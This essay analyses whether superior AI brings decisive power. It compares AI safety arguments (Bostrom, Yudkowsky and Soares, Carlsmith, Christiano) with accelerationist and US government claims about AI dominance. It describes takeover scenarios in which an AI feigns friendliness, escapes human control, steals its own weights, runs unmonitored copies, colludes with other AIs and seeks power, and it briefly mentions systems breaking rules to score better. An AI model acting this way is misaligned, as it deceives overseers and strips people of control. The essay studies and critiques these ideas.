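# Does intelligence bring decisive power? The shared premise in AI safety and accelerationist argument

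## What does it mean to say that intelligence brings decisive power?

Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence rests on the claim that the most capable AI, or whoever controls it, could come to dominate everyone else. People who want AI development slowed or stopped make this claim, and so do people who want it sped up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who warned that the kind of AI he was describing "could defeat all of humanity combined" if it were directed at that goal. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher whose essays urged the United States to build superintelligence before China, wrote that "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage."

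Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, two of which match these quotations. Believers in "dominance" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming superiority over all others. Believers in "extinction" expect AI to progress at much the same pace and gain much the same powers, but they also expect humans to lose the ability to correct or stop an AI that acts against their intentions. Only believers in a third doctrine, "replacement", reject the premise about power. They think AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing balance between states.

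### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on which humans it must match. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the well-educated individual, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans. Some of the definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) use other criteria, such as the ability to automate nearly all AI research. These differences matter here because a country that can run a million copies of an average office worker has a different asset from one that can run a million copies of its best weapons designer.

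Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo does not qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. Genewein and colleagues propose testing whether a system can reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. Even a system that passed would be, in the researchers' words, "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because the laws of physics and the limits of computation would still constrain it.

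"Intelligence" itself has a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense it is the ability to achieve goals across many domains. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a formula, which Genewein and colleagues take as their guide. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over every task that a computer could in principle represent, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, but it shows how much the wide sense of intelligence includes, since outmanoeuvring a rival is one of the tasks.

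The narrow sense of intelligence covers reasoning and problem-solving, which examinations and most AI benchmarks measure. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls giving the wide definition in conversation and being asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power. On the narrow definition, the link between intelligence and power looks loose, because people who excel at reasoning, such as physicists, do not run the world.

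An argument can switch between these two senses without anyone noticing. In the wide sense, it is close to a tautology that more intelligence means more power, and the question is whether AI companies are building that kind of intelligence. In the narrow sense, AI is plainly becoming more intelligent, and the question is whether power follows. Someone who takes the evidence from mathematics and code, then draws a conclusion from the wide definition, has not answered either question.

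Power is the ability to get outcomes that others resist, whether through force, wealth, authority or persuasion. Patel mainly emphasizes authority and trust, arguing that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate and act accordingly, which has little to do with the president's own intelligence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a researcher writing for the organisation Convergence Analysis. How large an advantage this requires depends on the opposition. Technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the entry on *Decisive strategic advantage*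 at the EA Forum, a discussion site. The same entry notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction. An AI that ruined civilisation and perished with it would never have held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

The holder of a decisive advantage might go on to create a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The word does not imply tyranny, since a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. A decisive advantage does not automatically lead to a singleton, because its holder could decline to use it.

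### Who makes the claim

AI safety advocates hold that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that preventing this should take priority. Some want a ban. In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine this appeal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, arguing on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it does not matter who "wins" the race, because nobody knows how to give such a system the preferences its makers intend.

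Accelerationists hold that companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few restraints. One of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wrote an essay against safety regulation in which he described "the single greatest risk of AI" as China winning global dominance while the West does not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the essay.

National-security officials and analysts think about AI in terms of the balance of power between states. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended that the government fund a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". Independent analysts are much more divided, and they raise several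 of the doubts discussed below.

These camps overlap. Aschenbrenner worries about both self-destruction and China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies should have a lasting lead, and the day before Trump's remark he said that the industry should slow down.

### Five steps from intelligence to domination

Nobody can test Karnofsky's sentence or Aschenbrenner's as it stands, because each combines several claims that require quite different evidence. The argument consists of the following claims.

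1. Greater intelligence gives greater ability to get one's way.
2. The leader stays ahead long enough to use the lead.
3. The leader converts the lead into wealth and weapons.
4. The wealth and weapons overcome the resistance of rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.
5. Someone identifiable controls the result.

Bostrom starts by observing that humans dominate other animals thanks to a slightly larger set of mental abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review excerpted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The two senses of intelligence cause the most trouble in Step 1, where a small difference in wording also matters. It is hard to deny that intelligence helps, but that doesn't settle how much power each further gain brings, or whether the returns shrink.

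A lead is the time by which one developer's or country's best AI is ahead of the next. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives gaps of a few months to a few years for some historical technology projects. Whether a gap of that size is enough depends partly on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts weeks, a rival three months behind may still be at human level when the leader has finished. Believers in the dominance doctrine add that once AI systems do the AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, so the gap widens and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The lead also has to last long enough for the leader to use it, so a six-month lead is of little use if the decisive weapon takes six years to field.

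Conversion means turning AI capability into wealth, weapons, influence or control. Amadori and colleagues list the expected products, which include coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, defences against nuclear missiles, and automated industries with vastly greater output. Somebody has to build and test all of these. Diffusion follows, which is the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, as distinct from its invention. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, and *A Definition of AGI* states that it does not directly predict economic diffusion from its cognitive scores. Step 3 is a bigger problem for the case for a national race than for some of the safety scenarios, because an AI that spread copies of itself through the internet and persuaded people to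 help it would need fewer factories, at least at first.

Rivals will respond, and the hardest to overpower would be a state with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a surprise attack. Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage from superintelligence to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a deterrent and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. As another reason for doubt, Mateusz notes that the United States failed to impose the political outcomes it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was by every measure stronger than its opponents. Mateusz's other example, the stone-age islanders of North Sentinel in the Bay of Bengal who still drive off visitors, is weaker because,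 as Mateusz partly concedes, no modern state has much to gain from subduing them.

In the dominance doctrine, the leader who gains decisive power is the state or company that operates the AI, while in the extinction doctrine it is the AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, list takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate dangers. Grace suggests that nobody might dominate. All the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without acting as one strategic unit, because different parties across society control them. She calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects power to be far more concentrated. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans" and pictured one to five companies, each running up to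 three top systems in a million copies, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything.

Domination by a particular actor requires all five steps. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only an illustration, and multiplying probabilities this way can make any long argument look weak. Someone who expects an enormous and sudden jump in capability will think it makes the later steps easy, and will put their probabilities close to one. That person disagrees with the sceptics mostly about the size and speed of the jump.

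### The weak form and the strong form

People use the same slogans for two claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that leadership in AI brings large advantages, such as faster growth, better weapons and more bargaining power. The strong claim is that it brings domination. A country could gain those advantages with only partial success at steps 1 to 3, but it would need to complete the whole chain to dominate.

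Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" fits either sense. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by placing the United States in a race for "global dominance in AI", which means leading the field, not necessarily using AI to dominate the world. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a claim about market share. In its response to the Future of Life Institute's statement, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral pause would give China "an enormous advantage", which is also much less than control of the world. Even careful writers conflate the two senses. Mateusz treats Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" as equivalent to Bostrom's decisive advantage, but a state can be militarily superior to every rival and still have to bargain with them.

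Someone can accept the weak form and reject the strong, as the technology analyst Dan Wang does in a letter that Sam Roggeveen discusses in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang thinks AI matters a great deal, and describes himself as "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". He says China's laboratories trail the American ones, but not by years, so the United States would probably lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless the advantage proved decisive at once. Roggeveen adds that getting the bomb first could have settled the Second World War, but it is much less clear that getting it second, third or fourth made such a difference during the Cold War.

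The two forms of the claim require different evidence. Higher revenue for American AI companies, or an American model that finds more software flaws than a Chinese one, supports the weak form, but neither shows whether a nuclear-armed rival would lack an effective reply. Mateusz describes outcomes between the two forms. In one, the United States becomes strong enough to be sure of winning a war against China and its partners, though with sizable losses. In another, it gains a privileged position in diplomacy but still has to compromise. Either would be a very large advantage but would not let Washington dictate the future. Mateusz also separates the claim that AI *could* in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can get such an AI soon, in the world as it is, and an argument for the first claim does not establish the second.

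Doubts about the strong form weaken Aschenbrenner's argument more than Karnofsky's. Aschenbrenner's promise depends on an advantage that its owner can use and survive, while Karnofsky's definition of "defeat" includes the case in which everyone is killed. As Mateusz observes, an AI might be able to destabilise or overrun civilisation without being able to reliably rearrange the geopolitical order in one country's favour.

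## How do AI safety writers get from superintelligence to control of the world?

The argument was first about the growth of machine intelligence, and claims about power were added later. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes this condition in an excerpt on Bookmate, and much of the book is about machines that don't meet it.

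### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, a machine with much more of it could speed up nearly everything people do. The 2014 book divides "nearly everything" into six abilities, which Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8* lists what an AI that wanted control would use each one for:

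- Intelligence amplification lets the AI improve its own mind.
- Strategising lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation wins it human support and helps it escape human control.
- Hacking brings in stolen computers, money and infrastructure, and offers another way to escape.
- Technology research produces weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity earns the money to pay for the rest.

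An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. This definition nearly assumes the conclusion, because a system that could out-plan every government, company and army put together would have little trouble taking over. The dispute is therefore over whether any system could reach that level.

Bostrom argues that an AI could use one ability to gain others. An AI that is good at AI research but bad with people could build itself social skills. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, quotes the claim that all other intellectual abilities are within "indirect reach" of a system able to raise its own intelligence. The AI could hack computers to run more copies of itself, use money to buy hardware and laboratory time, and persuade people to do the physical jobs that software cannot. It could use planning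 to decide which of these to pursue first.

Some of these trades look much easier than others. Turning research skill into social skill may take only computation and data, while turning money into an army takes factories, time and the consent of many people. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined an AI that traded shares until it owned a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it accepted that.

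Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. Second, the AI comes to do most of the work of improving itself, which sets off the intelligence explosion, and it develops any superpowers it still lacks. Third, it secretly prepares a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if necessary. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing humans to remove the opposition.

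The secret phase matters most for the question of power. The AI may still be weaker than its opponents during this phase, but they never organise against it because they do not know they are in a contest. Bostrom's scenario therefore depends on the intelligence explosion being either quick or well hidden, since governments would have time to respond if it took years in full view.

Paul Christiano, who later helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, objected to this in 2014 as a guest contributor to Katja Grace's summary of the book. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete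 everyone else. Even that would give it the equivalent of only $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output. Christiano thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely. A project that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same level.

A reader answered that nobody needs to out-produce the whole world, because it might be enough to control its armies or to steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano doubted this too. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, so a firm that dominated the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with seizing other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

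### Why the winner might form a singleton

The United States did not try to take control of the world when only it had the atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be less likely than a human group to show such restraint, partly because of its attitude to risk. Suppose an actor can either keep a fifth of the world's resources or toss a coin for all or nothing. Most people would refuse the coin toss, because a fifth of the world would get them nearly everything they want. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources as much as the last would accept, because a 50% chance of everything is worth more to it than a guaranteed fifth.

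Human groups also have trouble with loyalty. A general who plans a coup has to worry that the officers will refuse or plot a coup of their own. An AI made up of copies with the same goals would have less to fear from its own side. One reader in the discussion under Grace's summary pointed out that ultimate control would help even an AI that wanted only to prevent murder or the destruction of society.

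Bostrom thinks a singleton would then need fairly little intelligence. He describes a threshold of ability above which a patient, careful singleton with no opponents could take over much of the reachable universe. He thinks humans are already above that threshold but lack the unity and patience. The hard part of Bostrom's route is therefore getting rid of the opposition, which is also the part he can say least about.

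### Yudkowsky and Soares on the method nobody can name

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues, according to its publicity, that a superintelligence would beat humanity as easily as today's programs beat the best human chess players. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the contest to a cavalry regiment from 1825 meeting a modern army. They argue that an AI could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person, because transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. They add that it could remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality.

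Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follow a fictional AI called Sable. It steals its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. Then it gets into biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to make the danger concrete, but they do not claim to know how a real superintelligence would win, because they expect it to use science that humans do not yet have. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "one easy call" in a field where most things are hard to predict.

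Part of this reasoning is sound. A novice playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Someone who could predict all the program's moves would play as well as the program. So it is unreasonable to demand a detailed account of how a superintelligence would win before worrying about it.

But the novice's confidence comes from facts about chess that may not carry over to a conflict with a superintelligence. Chess programs have beaten people in a huge number of games, the rules leave almost nothing to luck, and both sides start with the same pieces. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation, and humans would start out controlling the power stations, the chip factories and the armies.

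The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* questions the comparison even within chess. Experts can understand most moves by AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games against the program Stockfish. These losses are weak evidence about human chances, because Stockfish is far better than any person. A comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* makes the stronger objection that where the world is chaotic, greater intelligence helps on average over a long time but may not decide any one contest. For example, a trained meteorologist would struggle to beat an amateur at guessing the weather on a single day next year.

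The claim that superintelligence would lead to control of the world by some unnamed method risks being unfalsifiable, because "superintelligence" has no agreed lower limit here. If an AI tried to take over and failed, a defender could always reply that it had not been intelligent enough, so no failure would count against the claim. The direct test would be to build a hostile superintelligence and see who wins. Nobody should want to run that test, but this alone isn't a fault in the claim, since plenty of true warnings are about things nobody should try.

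Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid this by saying in advance how weaker systems should perform. If intelligence overcomes material disadvantage, each more capable generation of AI should beat better-equipped opponents in simulated wars, negotiations and attacks on defended computer networks. Gains that levelled off well short of victory would be evidence against their claim.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book unfalsifiable mostly because of its theory of what AIs will want. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences cannot be tested on existing AI. As founders of an AI company, they have an interest in the matter. Another of their objections concerns power. The book draws a sharp line between AI too weak to kill everyone and AI that would succeed if it tried, but they see a long continuum. Microsoft,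 for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. If AI passes through a similar stage, people will see some failed or partly successful attempts to take power before one fully succeeds.

Rendall and colleagues defend the appeal to unknown methods against Fearon, who has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They also suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't support near-certainty, because a gorilla in that position would not know the odds.

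Kraus replies that people could have stopped Sable at each obstacle it gets past. Companies could guard their models' weights better, and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap AI models could check everything a more powerful model writes for signs of a plot. Microscopic factories might also be very hard to invent, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. And by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some working for humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another, since nobody knows how to keep them loyal. Their argument that humanity would lose therefore depends on their claim that alignment, the task of giving AI the goals its makers intend, is extremely difficult.

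### Versions that need no sudden jump

The researcher Kaj Sotala argued in 2016 that people debating fast and slow takeoffs had overlooked the more useful question: what an AI has to be good at, and how good, before it can win. A vast lead in every field would be enough, but an attack in just one field might also be enough if human defences could not stop it. In his example, an AI with only moderate skill in production and logistics becomes able to make diseases that medicine cannot contain. After the resulting collapse, it expands from drone factories it had bought legally.

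This requires much less of the AI, but it would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips after the people who supply them were gone. Rendall and colleagues cite Sotala on a related danger. If humans fear that an AI will gain an advantage over them, and the AI expects them to shut it down, both have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. An AI in that position might attempt a takeover well before it was sure of winning.

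Daniel Kokotajlo made a different case in 2019. Even if the future resembled the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, as Christiano forecast, he gave a chance of 30 per cent or more that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to gain a decisive advantage. He argued that the faster progress is, the bigger the advantage from a lead of any given length. At 100 times the pace, 30 years of industrial progress would take less than four months, so a project four months ahead would be like a country with weapons 30 years ahead of its rivals'.

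The leader would have to keep its discoveries to itself for those months, and could lose out by doing so. Christiano noted in 2014 that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology, because it is more useful when more people use it. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power.

Kokotajlo also doubts that a takeover would look like a war between humans and robots. In a comment under Grace's summary, he compared a takeover to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where local allies did much of the fighting. An AI might advise one side in a world war between human factions, or manipulate several of them, and somehow end up in charge. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar idea from the researcher Lukas Gloor, in which an AI sends its own source code to governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world.

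The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the danger into six premises. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would gain them, and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held, for the period up to 2070:

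1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
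6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The reason to expect power-seeking is that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. None of the premises requires a single AI, a sudden jump or a superintelligence. The fifth premise is the most relevant to whether intelligence brings decisive power. Carlsmith thought it slightly more likely than not that humanity would keep control even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat humanity's defeat as close to certain once a superintelligence exists.

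In Christiano's own account of how things could go wrong, the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, people lose control to many AI systems without any single one conquering the world. Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because it gets better results on whatever they can measure, such as profits or reported crime. Training also favours some systems that seek influence, because they behave well in order to gain more of it. These systems make a growing share of decisions for years while everything seems to work. Then a war or some other shock makes many of them fail or defect at about the same time, when people can no longer run the economy or the army without them.

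Rendall and colleagues describe a pressure in this direction. Actors that do not prioritize gaining power tend to lose influence to those that do, and states will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. A gradual loss of control may also be harder to resist than a coup, because no single handover looks worth fighting. But a gradual process would give people years to notice and correct failures.

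The versions differ a great deal in which of the five steps they need:

| Version | 1. Intelligence gives power | 2. The lead lasts | 3. Conversion | 4. Overcoming resistance | 5. Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes, across six abilities | Yes, and self-improvement widens it | Yes, at first in secret | Yes | One AI |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes, by an enormous margin | Not if rival AIs collude | Yes, using unknown science | Yes | One AI or several |
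| Sotala | Yes, perhaps in one field | Only until the attack | Little beforehand, more afterwards | Yes, perhaps by destruction | An AI |
| Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes, perhaps only for months | Yes | Yes | A project or its AI |
| Carlsmith | Yes, in tasks that bring power | No single leader needed | Yes | Yes, permanently | AI systems, perhaps many |
| Christiano (2019) | Yes, for AI systems together | No | Yes, but humans do it willingly | Only late on | AI systems, with no single ruler |

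Step 1 appears in every row. Step 2 is absent from some of the safety arguments, though the case for a national race depends on it.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano found the previous three to six months extremely alarming.

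The definition uses the word "systems" and does not require them to be copies of one AI or to obey a common ruler. So one of the best-known critics of Bostrom's single-project story can regard a takeover as a near-term danger without accepting that story. This is evidence about what informed people fear, but it does not show that the later steps would succeed.

The warning concerns rapid change rather than slow decline. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a week later, reports that without a slowdown Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, and that he expects an intelligence explosion on the way. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a lower figure for the takeover itself. The figures are compatible because an AI could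 become able to seize power without doing so. In 2014 Christiano thought an abrupt jump unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as an exceptional technology. His present alarm depends a good deal on speed, though still not on a single all-powerful machine.

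## Why do accelerationists and governments say that whoever leads in AI will dominate?

Accelerationists expect nearly as much from machine intelligence as Bostrom does, but they disagree with him about who will use it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, made the best-known version of their case in two 2023 essays. Governments use much of the same language but often mean something more modest.

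Someone who says that a country will dominate through AI may mean any of five things:

- Market share: its companies sell most of the world's AI.
- Technical standards: other countries build on its chips, models and rules, and find it expensive to switch.
- Economic growth: its economy outgrows all the others.
- Military superiority: it could expect to win a war against any rival.
- Control of other states: it can make them do as it wants.

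Only the last of these is domination in Bostrom's sense, and a country can have much of the others without it. American companies already supply most of the world's phone and computer operating systems, which gives the US government some leverage. In 2019 US trade restrictions cut the Chinese phone maker Huawei off from Google's apps. Huawei lost much of its business abroad, but then built its own operating system.

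### Andreessen keeps the power and drops the agent

In *Why AI will save the world*, Andreessen (2023) cites decades of research that found that more intelligent people do better at school and at work, earn more and live longer. He argues that without applied intelligence everyone would still live in mud huts, and that since AI can add to human intelligence, it should improve everything that intelligence has improved so far, from medicine to the arts. Shin (2023) describes the essay as a vision of a utopia of shared wealth.

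In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen called intelligence "the ultimate engine of progress". He linked progress to power by saying that the economic, cultural and military strength of democracies flows from their technological strength. The research he cites doesn't show this, because it compares individuals. A clever person earns more partly by beating other applicants to the best jobs, and that advantage would disappear if everyone became equally clever.

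A reader of Bostrom would find little to object to so far, but would disagree with Andreessen about what kind of thing AI is. Andreessen describes it as a technology that people own and control like any other. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he says that AI "doesn't have goals" and does not want to kill anyone, "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. In the manifesto, he claims more generally that people have always been the masters of technology and always will be.

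But something need not be alive to pursue a goal. A heat-seeking missile follows its target when the target turns. Rendall and colleagues reply similarly to people who think that only a conscious AI could be dangerous. Developers train AI systems to carry out increasingly complex strategies, and this works whether or not the systems experience anything. Some systems have already knowingly broken rules to score better. Andreessen could correctly answer that people chose the missile's target, but the question then becomes whether people can reliably choose an AI's targets, which safety advocates were already asking.

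Andreessen fears AI's owners rather than AI itself, and the Chinese Communist Party most of all. He says the party will spread its AI wherever China builds 5G phone networks, wherever it lends money under the Belt and Road programme of foreign construction, and through consumer apps such as TikTok, which he describes as front ends to a centralised system of command and control. The political control over other countries that he describes would come through telecoms contracts and popular apps, and would not need a superintelligence.

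Andreessen's remedy, quoted in Guzman (2023), is for companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". The essay sums this up as "We win, they lose." He treats Chinese networks and apps as instruments of control and American ones as ordinary products, a distinction many governments outside the West would want him to justify.

The politics of the AI race depend heavily on whether AI could have aims of its own. If it could, winning might not help the winner, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. If AI can only be a tool, the worst outcome is that the wrong people own it, and the sensible response is to build it before they do. Andreessen's case for speed therefore depends more on his claim that AI is a tool than on his claims about intelligence.

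### From Putin to the White House

The boldest official statement, and one of the earliest, came from Vladimir Putin, who told Russian students on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He did not explain how. He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. Politicians and commentators have quoted the remark ever since as evidence of what the great powers believe. But it was only a few sentences in a talk meant to interest young people in science, and Russia has never been close to leading in AI.

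American officials took up the word "dominance" in earnest in January 2025, when President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that building things such as power plants and chip factories would win the AI future. His goals concerned market share and standards. He wanted American AI to be the "gold standard worldwide" and the United States to be the partner of choice for countries that adopt it.

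Vance made a stronger claim about America's rivals, warning that authoritarian governments sell subsidised technology abroad to get inside other countries' information systems, and that a country which buys it chains itself to an authoritarian master. Andreessen describes the same mechanism. Vance also said that AI would never replace human beings, so his idea of leadership is unlikely to have depended on a machine that outperforms them at nearly everything.

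The AI Action Plan of July 2025 explains more clearly than any other official American text how leading in AI would bring dominance. The White House wrote that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". The reasoning is familiar from phones and computers, where developers write for the system with the most users and users choose the system with the most software. The administration therefore wanted to export the whole package, from chips to applications, to friendly countries before they bought from a rival. It also wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly to keep their "global military preeminence".

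This argument depends on the size of a country's AI ecosystem and has little to do with intelligence, since the country with the largest ecosystem need not have the most intelligent model. The White House wrote that the main bottleneck was often slow adoption by large organisations rather than a shortage of good models. A plan to win an intelligence explosion would have had different priorities.

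Businesses welcomed the plan, according to a White House release archived by the American Presidency Project. The oil company Chevron praised the plan's energy policy and said it was ready to supply the power. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that began with money from Facebook, said the plan would help the United States beat China in a "high-stakes tech race". Both had commercial reasons to like the idea of a race, but they could still be right about it.

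Trump's own remarks in 2026 were broader and vaguer. In January he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true, because experts put China's models only a few months behind, although the American lead in chips was much larger. In July he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), but that is true by definition. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* says he cast AI as the key to military and economic supremacy, but that is the reporter's description.

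In September, after several AI company leaders had called for a slowdown, Trump wrote the slogan in capitals: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Superville and Tang report that he also suggested winning would help deal with the risks. That follows if the risk is a hostile owner, but not if the risk is that nobody can control the system. Trump dismissed the second possibility on 21 September, insisting that robots would not be attacking humans any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

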